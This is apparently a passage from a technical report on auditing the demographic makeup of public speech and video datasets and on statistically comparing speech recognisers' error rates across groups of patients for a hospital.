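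Matias and colleagues built a dataset, also called Skin Tone in the Wild, to train classifiers that work better on ordinary photographs. It has 42,313 images of 3,564 people, and each person has one Monk label for all their images. One annotator labelled everyone, and two others independently labelled 1,000 of the people. On average, the annotators chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time, but their labels were within one tone of each other 88% of the time. An auditor can therefore rely on a distinction between tones 2 and 8 much more than on one between 4 and 5.

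Their best classifier identified the exact skin tone in 43% of images of new people from the same dataset, but in only 26% and 27% of images from two datasets collected by others. General-purpose AI models do little better on an easier task. *TrueSkin* (2025) found that most of the models it tested were right 40–50% of the time on a six-tone scale and tended to choose lighter tones.

A flawed test can also produce a high advertised accuracy. When Matias and colleagues let photographs of the same people appear in both the training and test data, their classifier's average accuracy across the tones was about 91%, compared with 36% on people it had never seen. The hospital should ask whether a vendor tested its labelling software on new people. For its own ward video, the hospital would do better to have several annotators label each person from a few well-lit frames.

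### Correcting for label errors

If the auditor knows how often a classifier errs, a formula can correct the overall count. Suppose a classifier puts 10% of speakers in a group. Earlier tests showed that it finds 80% of true members (its sensitivity) and correctly excludes 95% of everyone else (its specificity). If the true share is *p*, the share it flags is

0.10 = 0.80*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*),

because it flags 80% of members and, wrongly, 5% of the others. Solving for *p* gives

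*p* = (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%.

Among 1,000 speakers, about 67 belong to the group. The classifier flags 53 of them, plus 47 people who don't belong to it. The correction fixes the total but cannot identify the 47 wrong labels, so the 100 flagged speakers would be a poor sample for measuring the group's error rate.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, and machine learning researchers call it "adjusted classify and count". Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, explain that it assumes the classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity on the new data as on the data used to measure them. If noisier recordings change either figure, the correction will be wrong. In all three cases below the classifier flags 10% of speakers, and an auditor using the old figures would report 6.7%:

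| Sensitivity on the new data | Specificity on the new data | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 95% | 11.1% |
| 80% | 90% | 0% |

In the last case, every flagged speaker is a mistake. Changes of this size do occur. In *Fairness Without Labels*, Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested a ready-made gender classifier on mostly East Asian faces. It correctly classified 97.9% of men but only 48.6% of women. At those rates, it would label 25% of the people in a dataset with equal numbers of men and women as female.

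The remedy is to measure the error rates again on a sample of the new data, using self-reports or careful annotation. The sample should resemble the recordings the auditor wants to count. In their study of search results, Jaenich and colleagues re-estimate the error rates for each search, using labelled items that it retrieves.

A small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the auditor checks 200 non-members and finds a specificity of 95%, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 92% to 98%. The corrected share would then range from 2.8% to 10.3%, even if the sensitivity were known exactly. The formula can also give a negative share, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes. This happens when the classifier flags fewer people than its false alarm rate alone would predict.

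Rare groups are the hardest to count this way. If one speaker in 1,000 has a condition and the specificity is 99%, false alarms outnumber true members by at least ten to one. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, avoided this problem by screening the reports first and applying its correction only to those the screen selected, about 78% of which were real cases. A hospital looking for recordings of a rare speech disorder could also narrow the search first, then have a specialist listen to the remaining recordings.

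### Counting people, hours and combinations

Once the auditor has labels, they have to decide whether to count people or hours of recording. For example, a speech dataset might have 50 speakers over 75 who each recorded one hour, and 50 younger speakers who each recorded nine. The dataset is balanced by speaker, but the older people supply only 10% of the hours. The younger voices will probably dominate training. For testing, the number of people matters more, because extra hours from one speaker reveal little about others.

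Dividing a group's share of the dataset by its share of the target population gives a ratio that is above 1 if the group is over-represented and below 1 if it is under-represented. If 40% of a hospital's patients are over 75, and this age group makes up 50% of the speakers in a dataset but 10% of the hours, the ratio is 50/40 = 1.25 by speaker and 10/40 = 0.25 by hours.

Simpson's diversity index, like Shannon entropy, measures balance from the groups' shares, *s*ᵢ. It is 1 − Σ *s*ᵢ², the chance that two random draws come from different groups. The index here is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5 by speaker, the maximum for two groups, but 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18 by hours. It would still be 0.18 if older people supplied 90% of the hours, so the auditor also needs the ratios to see which group is underrepresented.

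Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, compared 17 such measures on 20 datasets of facial expressions and found many of them redundant. One of the easier measures to interpret is the effective number of groups, 1 / Σ *s*ᵢ². Measured by hours, the example has 1 / 0.82, or about 1.2, effective groups.

The Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income, measures how unequally the hours are spread across individual speakers. It is the average difference in hours between two randomly drawn speakers, divided by twice the mean. A value of 0 means that everyone recorded the same amount, and a value near 1 means that one person in a large group recorded almost everything. In the example, half of all pairs differ by eight hours and the rest don't differ, so the average difference is four hours. The mean is five hours, so the coefficient is 4 / (2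 × 5) = 0.4.

The Gini coefficient is most useful within a group. Suppose a vendor advertises 100 hours of dysarthric speech from ten people. If one of them recorded 91 hours and the others an hour each, the coefficient is 0.81, and a recogniser trained on the data may learn that person's voice far better than dysarthria in general.

A dataset can be balanced on every attribute and still have nobody in some combinations:

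| | Grew up with the language | Learned it as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 75 or under | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Both sets of totals are perfectly even, but there are no older people who learned the language as adults, a group the hospital certainly treats. A tester also could not tell whether a difference between the two age groups came from age or accent. Cramér's V measures this kind of link between attributes on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association, as here).

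Dominguez-Catena and colleagues mainly use this kind of measure to quantify links between people's demographic groups and the labels a system must learn. For example, if young volunteers acted out all the falls in the detector's training data, and older patients appeared only in footage of ordinary movement, the detector could learn to treat youth as a sign of falling.

### Reporting what is unknown

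For each attribute, the auditor should state how many people have no label and where the other labels came from. Suppose 60% of speakers gave their age, and 10% of those were over 75. Speakers known to be over 75 then make up 6% of the dataset. If everyone who left the question blank were over 75, the share would be 46%. An auditor who reports 10% is assuming that people who didn't answer are as likely to be over 75 as those who did.

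Very small counts can make people identifiable, particularly when the table combines age, accent and disability. The auditor can publish "fewer than five" instead of the exact number, and the hospital can still see that the dataset has too few people in that group to test it.

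## Who is in the speech and video datasets in use

Many developers train on the same public datasets, so the hospital can find answers to some of its questions in published audits before asking the vendor. The audits contain much more information about where recordings came from than about who is in them.

### Sources and makers

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) traced 95 speech datasets and 104 video datasets to their original sources. The older speech datasets relied mainly on telephone calls, audiobooks and people recruited for the purpose. Since 2018 internet video has overtaken all of these, and YouTube now supplies 69% of the speech hours and 71% of the video hours. Nobody has a register of the people who appear on YouTube, so a dataset drawn from it can't be compared with a known population. Such a dataset probably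 contains many practised presenters and few people who find talking difficult.

A few very large datasets can dominate totals like these. Of the 573,522 hours of speech that Agnew and colleagues list in *Sound Check*, 400,000 come from one dataset, VoxPopuli, which consists entirely of recordings from the European Parliament. By that count, most of the speech comes from a parliament rather than YouTube. But only a small fraction of VoxPopuli has transcripts, so it is less useful for training a speech recogniser than its size suggests.

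Longpre and colleagues also recorded which organisations created each dataset, and assigned each organisation to the country of its headquarters. The shares by continent are as follows:

| | Speech datasets | Speech hours | Video datasets | Video hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3.6% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Asia | 35.7% | 38.8% | 25.2% | 23.1% |
| Europe | 30.4% | 18.8% | 24.4% | 22.0% |
| North America | 30.4% | 42.4% | 48.0% | 38.2% |
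| Oceania | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 16.7% |
| South America | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

The audit used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the data is by country, where 0 would mean that all countries contributed equally. The coefficient is 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. Neither has changed significantly since 2013, and the small drop for video could be due to chance. More countries contribute each year, but the established ones have also kept adding data.

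A dataset's creators and its speakers may live in different countries. Mozilla is based in the United States, but volunteers for its Common Voice project record in many languages, including Pashto. Most of the speech hours the table attributes to Asia come from YODAS, a dataset of speech taken from YouTube. The table shows that organisations outside Africa and South America nearly always choose the sources and decide which facts about speakers to record, but it can't establish that African voices are missing from the recordings.

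### Languages, and words about groups

Agnew and colleagues checked the languages of 77 speech datasets and found that 50 were solely in English and seven solely in Mandarin. Researchers also concentrate on a few datasets. Of the 59 speech papers in the review, 35 used LibriVox or something derived from it, so a count of datasets greatly understates the influence of LibriVox's volunteer readers.

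None of the nine datasets that the team examined closely in its audit documents race or disability, though a few specialist collections do record speakers' disabilities. Some of the nine contain music or sound effects, where the omission matters less, but four consist of speech: Common Voice, LibriVox, GigaSpeech and VCTK. Only Common Voice and VCTK document age. The audit lists Common Voice as having no accent information, although its contributors can describe their accents, so even a careful audit needs to be checked against the data.

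The team also counted words about groups. In every dataset except Common Voice, "man" appeared two to ten times as often as "woman". Across the datasets, "Muslim" appeared about a thousand times, and "Christian" about 3.5 times as often. Such counts can differ greatly from the mix of speakers. LibriVox's books, for example, are often over a century old, so the word counts mostly reflect what their authors wrote about. Yet LibriSpeech, which comes from LibriVox, has nearly equal numbers of male and female readers.

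### Gender and age in speech datasets

Counting speakers directly is often impossible because the information is missing. In *Gender Representation in Open Source Speech Resources*, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2020) looked for gender information in 66 speech corpora that can be downloaded free from OpenSLR. They found none for 24 of the corpora. All but one of the other 42 gave the number of men and women, but only five gave the amount of speech from each.

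Where counts were available, the speakers were almost evenly split, with 3,050 women and 3,022 men. Much of that balance was deliberate, because LibriSpeech, which supplied 2,484 of the speakers, was designed to balance the sexes. Most of the other corpora contained speech that researchers had recruited people to record. The remaining four were small corpora of existing speech, such as TED talks, and only 32% of their speakers were women. These four had only 210 speakers in total, but they suggest that women may be underrepresented when developers collect speech from the web without checking who is speaking.

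Very uneven corpora can also distort a total. Men supplied two-thirds of the utterances in the corpora that reported them by gender, but without three of those corpora, the numbers for men and women were about equal.

Speech datasets in some languages are still poorly documented. *Arab Voices* (2026) examined 28 Arabic speech datasets and found that 16 gave speakers' gender and only six gave their ages. In seven of the datasets, one gender accounted for over 80% of the speech. Where ages were available, the vast majority of speakers were under 40, so a hospital with many patients over 75 would learn little from testing a system on these datasets.

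### The accents of Common Voice

Many contributors to Common Voice don't give their age or gender. Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, used release 23 of the English collection, which has 98,579 speakers. No age was available for 36% of them. Another filter removed the 39% who had no recorded gender or were non-binary or transgender. After further filtering by accent and number of recordings, 11,209 speakers remained, or 11% of the total:

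| Accent | Share of the remaining speakers |
|---|---|
| United States | 51% |
| England | 15% |
| India and South Asia | 15% |
| Canada | 6% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 6% |
| Other | 7% |

Of these speakers, 80% were men and 5% were in the oldest of three age bands. The researchers partly determined this mix by aiming to keep only five broad accent categories, which don't cover Scottish or Nigerian speakers, for instance. The table therefore describes the speakers who are easiest to use in accent research, and the other 89% may be quite different.

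The mix of speakers can also change quickly. The Pashto collection had about 108,000 clips in release 23 and about 2.4 million in release 24. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) reports that 98% of the speakers in the earlier release had not given their gender, which made it impossible to assess the gender balance. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) reports that people in their twenties and thirties recorded 79% of the clips in the later release. People known to be 60 or over recorded about 2,200 clips, less than 0.1%. A vendor that says it used Common Voice should therefore name the language and the release.

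### Speaker recognition and emotion

Developers of voice checks use different datasets. *Benchmark Dataset Dynamics, Bias and Privacy Challenges in Voice Biometrics Research* (Rusti, Pnacek(ova) and colleagues, 2023) reviews 671 papers on speaker recognition from 2012 to 2021. In the earlier years, researchers relied mostly on Switchboard and Mixer, two American collections largely of telephone calls. Most of the people in Switchboard were college students. In Mixer, the number of recordings falls sharply with age, and women and non-smokers are over-represented.

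VoxCeleb, which contains YouTube clips of celebrities, later displaced both. One part has 1,251 speakers, 55% of them men, and the other has 6,112, 61% of them men. The makers used each person's citizenship, taken from Wikipedia, as a guide to their accent, which would mislabel an actor who grew up in Glasgow and became an American citizen. They also used face recognition to confirm that the right person was speaking. If it failed on someone, that person's voice could have dropped out of the dataset, so bias in face recognition can carry over into speech data. Actors and singers also have unusual control over their voices, so they don't represent well how patients speak.

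The standard test set for VoxCeleb's first part is far smaller, with 40 speakers, all with names beginning with E and most of them American men. Of the 103 papers from 2020 that Rusti and colleagues reviewed, 13 tested their systems only on this set. Forty people can't cover the ages and first languages found in one hospital, let alone combinations of them. A vendor that quotes a VoxCeleb result should specify which speakers it used for testing.

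Datasets for emotion recognition, which labels a voice or face as angry or happy, for example, document gender better than age or ethnicity. *Representational bias in expression and annotation of emotions in audiovisual databases* (Saakyan, Hakobyan and Drimalla, 2021) reviewed 130 emotion datasets from 1996 to 2020. Some contain only sound, some only images or video, and some both. Gender figures were available for 94 datasets, and most were close to balanced. Only 49 gave an age range, which ran on average from about 20 to 45. Even those ranges can make a dataset look more varied in age than it is, because a single 70-year-old extends the range as far as a hundred would.

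Only 53 of the datasets included any information about race or ethnicity, and 46 gave figures. White people appeared in 33 datasets and made up an average of 81% of the participants in them. Black people appeared in eight, with an average share of 9%, and Latino or Hispanic people also appeared in eight, with an average share of 7%. Information about annotators was even scarcer, and only nine datasets included their ages. This omission is serious for emotion data because annotators' judgements often serve as the correct answers.

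### Everyday actions on video

Kinetics, a dataset widely used for action recognition, was checked for gender balance unusually early. Its first version contained 306,245 YouTube clips of 400 actions. In *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017) reported that for 340 of the actions, either the clips weren't dominated by one gender or gender was mostly impossible to tell, because some clips showed only hands and others showed people who were too small or too heavily clothed. The paper doesn't separate these two groups, so it doesn't show that 85% of the actions are balanced. The remaining 60 actions included "shaving beard" and "dunking basketball", which showed mostly men, and "cheerleading", which showed mostly women.

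The Kinetics paper reports only a preliminary look at age and race, gives no breakdown of either, and leaves a thorough analysis to future work with social scientists. A hospital can't tell from the paper whether Kinetics shows many people over 75, or what those people are doing.

Recruiting participants makes it easier to collect demographic information. For *Ego4D* (2021), teams in nine countries gave people wearable cameras and recorded 3,670 hours of their daily lives in 74 cities. Of the 931 camera wearers, 45% were women and 96, or about 10%, were over 50. But the cameras mostly film other people and show little of the wearer's body except the hands. These figures therefore describe whose activities were recorded, but not who else is visible. They would be a poor guide to population coverage for a fall detector, which has to recognise a whole body from across a room.

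Its successor, *Ego-Exo4D* (2023), adds cameras that film the wearer from outside, so the published figures describe people who are visible on screen. The wearers were aged 18 to 74, which excludes people as old as the hospital's patients over 75, and 60% were men and 37% women. They reported more than 24 ethnicities, but answering was optional, each location used its own categories, and the teams in California, New York and Pittsburgh didn't collect ethnicity. The answers therefore can't be combined into reliable worldwide shares.

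### Pedestrians

Developers of self-driving cars train person detectors on street scenes. For *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), two annotators labelled the gender and age of pedestrians in four driving datasets. In three of them (CityPersons and the day and night versions of EuroCity Persons), dark-skinned people were so scarce that the researchers decided not to label skin tone. The fourth, BDD100K, already had skin-tone labels for about 5,500 of its pedestrians. Among these, light-skinned people outnumbered dark-skinned people by more than three to one, according to *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023).

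That paper also reports that the four datasets contain similar numbers of men and women but far more adults than children. The annotators only labelled people who took up enough of the image, and children take up less of it than adults at the same distance, so the true imbalance may be somewhat smaller. Children's share of pedestrians also varies between streets, for example between those near schools and main roads.

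### Faces in deepfake datasets

Developers train deepfake detectors on datasets of genuine videos and manipulated ones, in which one person's face is often swapped onto another's body. *The Effectiveness of Temporal Dependency in Deepfake Video Detection* (2022) lists what the makers of several such datasets disclosed. It found no demographic information for DF-TIMIT, and for FaceForensics++ only that most of the people were women. The makers of DFDC, a large dataset for a public contest, said that "appearance" was balanced but didn't explain how.

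Other researchers have had to add the labels. For *GBDF* (2022), a gender-balanced dataset assembled from existing ones, they labelled gender by hand. Face swaps make this harder because the face and body may belong to people of different genders or ethnicities. About 35% of the fakes in FaceForensics++ had such mismatches, and *GBDF* excludes them. *Age-Diverse Deepfake Dataset* (2025) describes a broader effort in which researchers labelled five datasets for traits including age and skin colour, and found imbalances in several of them.

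Celeb-DF has more published figures than most datasets, but they conflict. *Celeb-DF++* (2025), which extends the dataset, reports 590 real videos of 59 celebrities, with subjects 56.8% male and 43.2% female. No whole number of men out of 59 gives 56.8%, but 335 videos out of 590 does, so the percentages are probably shares of videos, in which a celebrity with 20 videos would count 20 times.

Using labels from other researchers, *FairReL* (2026) gives the following numbers of samples for Celeb-DF and DFDC, leaving out people whose race was labelled "Others":

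| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF, men | 81,194 | 600 | none |
| Celeb-DF, women | 5,389 | 30 | none |
| DFDC, men | 21,755 | 9,603 | 2,144 |
| DFDC, women | 18,502 | 9,306 | 1,915 |

By this count, women make up 6% of Celeb-DF, compared with 43% in the makers' figures. The samples far outnumber the videos, so they are presumably frames, and they may include fakes as well as real footage. Neither difference obviously explains such a large gap, so the labels need rechecking before anyone relies on the gender balance. Celeb-DF's 30 samples of Black women are too few for a useful estimate of the error rate for that group, particularly as they could all show the same person. DFDC has much better coverage of Black women, but only 6% of its samples show Asian people.

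### Unaudited and private data

Many widely used video datasets appear to have no published demographic audit, not even a partial one. These include three older action datasets (UCF-101, HMDB-51 and ActivityNet) and two much larger collections from YouTube (YouTube-8M and HowTo100M). WebVid-10M, a collection of captioned stock footage, is a partial exception. The number of clips in a dataset is a poor guide to the number of people in it. UCF-101 has 13,320 clips from about 2,500 videos, and Kay and colleagues mention that seven of the clips show the same person brushing their hair.

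An auditor could run classifiers on these collections, but the results would be rough. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) applied two classifiers to faces from a huge web collection of still images. One estimated that 57–61% of the faces were male, and the other put the share above 70%. They also managed to download only 464,161 of the roughly one million images they had sampled. Datasets of YouTube links have the same weakness, because the videos still online may show a different mix of people from those a developer originally used.

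Companies' private collections are even harder to assess. Agnew and colleagues note that OpenAI trained its Whisper recogniser on 680,000 hours of audio and has not said where the audio came from. Google disclosed that it trained another speech model, BigSSL, on a million hours from YouTube, but the source alone is not enough to establish who was speaking. Newer collections are far larger. One pretraining stage of Qwen3-ASR used 40 million hours, about 50 times the total in the 95 speech datasets that Longpre and colleagues audited.

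Private data might fill some of the gaps in public datasets or repeat them on a larger scale, but outsiders can't tell which without access to the recordings or reliable records about the speakers. A vendor may be able to tell a hospital how many hours of speech it has in each language but not how many speakers are over 75 or have dysarthria. If it collected the speech from the web and transcribed it by machine, it probably never asked the speakers for this information.

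## Measuring whether a system works equally well for each group

After checking who is in the datasets, the hospital has to test the recogniser on people from every group on its list. The tester chooses a set of recordings, calculates an error rate for each speaker, averages those rates within each group, and compares the groups. They then check whether something other than group membership explains the difference, and report how uncertain the result is.

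### Test sets made for comparing groups

Most benchmarks record too little about their speakers to compare groups. Three public datasets do better, because their makers paid people to take part and collected details about them. Meta made two of them. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes Fair-Speech, which has about 26,500 voice commands. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes 26,467 videos of people speaking to a camera. The audio company Sonos made the third, which has 170,413 requests to a music player (Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues, 2024, *Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset*).

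| | Fair-Speech | Casual Conversations v2 | Sonos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 593 | 5,567 | 1,038 |
| Location | United States | Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the United States, Vietnam | United States |
| Speech | Commands in the speaker's own words | A passage from a novel, and answers to simple questions | Requests read from a script |
| Group labels | Age, gender, ethnicity, first language, income | Age, gender, language, disability, skin tone, country | Age, gender, dialect |
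| People left out | Under 18, over 65, non-binary people | Children, and everyone in Africa and Europe | Under 9, non-binary people |
| Labels left out | Disability | Ethnicity | Disability, and ethnicity for all but 98 speakers |

None of these datasets covers the hospital's older patients well. Fair-Speech stops at 65 because too few older people took part, and most of the people in Casual Conversations v2 are under 40. Sonos puts everyone from 55 to 100 in one band. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition*, a 2026 study that used the Sonos data, dropped that band because the people in it probably differed too much from one another.

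Casual Conversations v2 is the only one of the three with disability labels, but they are yes-or-no answers, so a tester can't separate mild dysarthria from severe. The sample record that Porgali and colleagues publish has no transcript of the unscripted speech, so a tester would have to transcribe it before measuring errors. The dataset labels actions such as standing, walking, sitting and lying down, but not falling, so the hospital could use it to check whether a detector finds people but not whether it recognises a fall.

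Whether speech is scripted or free also affects what a test can measure. A script gives everyone the same words, so differences in wording can't cause a gap between groups, but it also removes a dialect's grammar and vocabulary. According to its makers, Fair-Speech gave people broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song, and let them choose the words. A gap measured on Fair-Speech could therefore come partly from what people said, although *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) treats the dataset as a set of fixed sentences.

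The choice of score also matters. Sekkat and colleagues count a request as correct only if the system identifies both the action and every detail, such as the song title, because mishearing a title spoils a request in a way that missing a "please" doesn't. The hospital could likewise count wrong drug names and doses separately from other errors. It would be sensible to use the public datasets to rule out weak systems, then test the rest on consultations with the hospital's own patients.

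### Averaging by speaker

Suppose three patients with dysarthria record 1,000 words between them. Two record 100 words each and have a word error rate (WER) of 10%. The third records 800 words and has a WER of 40%. Pooling all the words gives a WER of 34%, which mostly reflects the third patient's recordings. Averaging the three patients' WERs gives 20%.

Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, recommend averaging by speaker. If *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are the error rates of a group's *n* speakers, the group's error rate is

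*E* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*.

They also leave out speakers whose error rates are more than three standard deviations from the mean, because one extreme speaker can dominate a small group's results. Some people in Fair-Speech had an average WER above 100%, which can happen when a recogniser inserts many words that nobody said. Excluding such people may be reasonable in a study of how a system typically treats a group, but it is risky for a hospital, because the patients whom the system almost never understands may be the ones it is most likely to harm. The tester should listen to the extreme recordings and exclude only those with a technical fault, such as a broken microphone.

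### Four ways to compare groups

Let *W* be the error rate of the group that the system serves worst and *B* the rate of the group it serves best. Four measures are common:

- absolute gap = *W* − *B*
- relative gap = (*W* − *B*) / *B*
- worst-to-best ratio = *W* / *B*
- worst-group error = *W*

The relative gap is always the ratio minus one, so those two measures rank systems in the same order. The others can disagree with them, as two imaginary recognisers show:

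| | Best-served group | Worst-served group | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Ratio | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4% | 12% | 8 points | 200% | 3.0 | 12% |
| System B | 24% | 30% | 6 points | 25% | 1.25 | 30% |

Every patient would be better off with System A, even though System B looks fairer on three of the four measures. Ginjala and colleagues found a real example among nine speech recognisers. The recogniser with the fewest errors for Black speakers had the largest relative gap between Black and White speakers, because it made so few errors for White speakers. The one with the smallest relative gap got about 42% of Black speakers' words wrong. The researchers advise reporting each group's error rate alongside any relative measure.

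Published relative gaps are also hard to compare because researchers divide by different error rates. Veliche and colleagues divide by the higher error rate instead of the lower one, which would change System A's relative gap from 200% to 67%. Ratios can exaggerate small differences as well. Error rates of 1% and 2% have a ratio of 2 but differ by only one word in a hundred.

The hospital should probably give most weight to worst-group error and the absolute gap, because the work of correcting a transcript depends on how many words are wrong.

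### How many speakers a test needs

A measured gap may be due to chance, and a small test can easily miss a real one. The number of speakers needed to detect a gap depends on its size, *d*, and the standard deviation between speakers, *s*. If each group has *n* speakers and the same standard deviation, each group's average has a standard error of *s* / √*n*, and the difference between two groups' averages has a standard error of *s*√(2/*n*).

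A test reports a gap if the measured difference is more than *z*ₐ standard errors from zero. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, which looks for a gap in either direction, *z*ₐ is 1.96. If there is no true gap, chance will produce a difference that large only 5% of the time. If there is a true gap, the measured differences will scatter around *d*. For 80% of them to pass the threshold (a power of 80%), *d* has to be *z*ᵦ = 0.84 standard errors above it. Therefore

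*d* = (*z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ) × *s*√(2/*n*),

and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2(*z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ)² *s*² / *d*².

Herron and colleagues suggest a spread of 15 points and a gap of 10 points as reasonable values. With these values, a two-sided test needs 2 × 2.8² × 15² / 10², or about 35 speakers per group. A one-sided test, which checks only whether one particular group gets worse service, has a *z*ₐ of 1.64 and needs about 28. Herron and colleagues call their test one-sided, but their figure of 35 is for a two-sided test. Detecting a gap of 2 points, a fifth of the size, with a two-sided test requires 25 times as many speakers, or about 880 per group.

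By this standard, Fair-Speech has enough speakers in five of its seven ethnic groups to detect a 10-point gap. It has too few speakers who are Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islanders (22) or of Middle Eastern or North African origin (17).

If 2% of the hospital's patients have dysarthria, a proportional sample would need 1,750 people to include 35 of them. If the spread is 25 points among dysarthric speakers, as in the earlier example, and 10 points among everyone else, 2*s*² in the formula becomes 25² + 10², and the test needs about 57 speakers per group. A proportional sample would then need about 2,850 people, so recruiting patients with dysarthria separately is far cheaper.

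*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) covers groups of unequal size and yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a detector caught a fall. For these outcomes, *p*(1 − *p*) replaces *s*² for each group, where *p* is the group's detection rate. To distinguish a detection rate of 90% from one of 80%, the hospital would need about 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.1², or 196 falls per group. It would need more if several falls came from the same patient.

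Medical datasets often fall far short of such numbers. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict clinical risk, examined 78 patient groups. Its simulations suggest that detecting a five-point gap with 80% power would take 8,000 to 12,000 patients per group. The median group had 308, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

### Why extra recordings can't replace speakers

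A formula shows how little extra recordings from one speaker reveal about the rest of the group. If one speaker's recordings have a spread of *w*, and each speaker makes *m* recordings, the standard error of the group's average is

√( (*s*² + *w*²/*m*) / *n* ).

More recordings shrink only the part with *w*. With *s* = 15 points and *w* = 30 points, a budget of 1,000 recordings gives very different results depending on how the tester divides it:

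| Speakers | Recordings per speaker | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.1 points |

Even with unlimited recordings, ten speakers would still leave a standard error of 4.7 points.

A tester who treats every recording as independent evidence will be overconfident. In *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021) simulated two groups with identical true error rates and 5,000 recordings each. With 100 speakers per group and a large spread between speakers, the usual method found a significant gap 43% of the time instead of the expected 5%. The same problem appeared in real data from LibriSpeech, where the usual method found significantly fewer errors for men than for women on one test set with 40 speakers, and significantly more on another with 33. Neither difference was significant once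 the analysis allowed for variation between speakers.

Sekkat and colleagues treat recordings as independent, arguing that modelling speakers would complicate the method for little benefit. Their test set has 94,504 recordings but only 572 speakers, so the simulations suggest that their tests report significant differences too often. Their largest gaps may well be real, but the small ones need a new analysis by speaker.

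### Confounders and the gender gap in Fair-Speech

A confounder is something that differs between groups and also affects errors, so a tester can mistake its effect for an effect of group membership. Herron and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which one man in 20 but only one woman in 100 has Parkinson's disease, which can make speech harder to recognise. A recogniser would make more errors for the men even if it treated healthy men and women identically.

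They argue that something similar happened with Fair-Speech. Recognisers make far more errors on its male speakers than on its female ones, in some cases over twice as many. But the recognisers also make the most errors on Black speakers, and far more of the recordings from Black speakers come from men than from women.

Some invented numbers show how this can distort the result. Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 10% for Black speakers and 4% for everyone else, whatever their gender. If 60% of the men and 10% of the women in the test are Black, the averages are

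men: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6%

women: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6%.

The test shows a gender gap of 3 points, although gender has no effect on the recogniser.

To remove this distortion, Herron and colleagues compared three recognisers' error rates for men and women who shared the same age band, ethnicity, first language and income level. The overall gender gap was no longer statistically significant. Women had much higher error rates than men in some combinations of these traits, and much lower rates in others. An odd result, in which people aged 31 to 45 fared worse than both younger and older adults, also disappeared, but the higher error rate for Black speakers remained.

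This is good evidence that the mix of speakers accounts for much of the gender gap, but it doesn't prove that gender has no effect. Dividing 593 people by five attributes leaves very few in each combination, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate gap. Herron and colleagues go too far in saying they can reasonably rule out broad effects of gender, age and income.

Comparing similar people in this way is a form of matching. It is easy to explain, but Liu and colleagues point out that it throws away data on people who have no match, and that good matches may not exist. Matching on each attribute separately can also leave the groups with different combinations of attributes. For example, all the over-75s could be women in one group and men in the other. Herron and colleagues criticize Koenecke and colleagues' 2020 comparison of Black and White speakers for balancing age and gender but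 not their combination.

Regression keeps everyone in the analysis and estimates the effects of several factors together. Liu and colleagues recommend a mixed-effects Poisson regression, which models the number of errors in a recording:

log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + group effect + speaker effect + effects of other factors.

The group effect is "fixed", meaning that the model estimates one value for each group. The speaker effect is "random", meaning that the model treats the speakers as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much they vary. Because the model works with logarithms, each effect multiplies the number of errors per word. A group effect of 0.33 means that a group has *e*^0.33, or about 1.39, times as many errors per word as the comparison group.

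In another simulation, Liu and colleagues gave two groups the same underlying error rate and added a confounder, such as noise, that raised errors by 11%. The confounder affected 90% of the recordings from one group and 10% of those from the other. A simple comparison produced a false gap 83% of the time, compared with 5% for a regression that included the confounder.

A regression can adjust only for factors that the tester includes. Veliche and colleagues used regression on Fair-Speech and found that men had 1.39 times as many errors as women. The model they describe has terms for gender and speaker but none for ethnicity, so it accounts for repeated recordings from the same speaker but not for confounding by ethnicity. Sekkat and colleagues compared models with and without additional attributes. In their data, a small difference between men and women disappeared once they included dialect,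 because the dialect group with the most errors contained an unusually high share of women.

Datasets can also differ in difficulty, so a tester who takes one accent from an easy dataset and another from a hard one will confuse the effect of the accent with the effect of the dataset. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) deals with this by using speakers of mainstream US English as the comparison group within each dataset.

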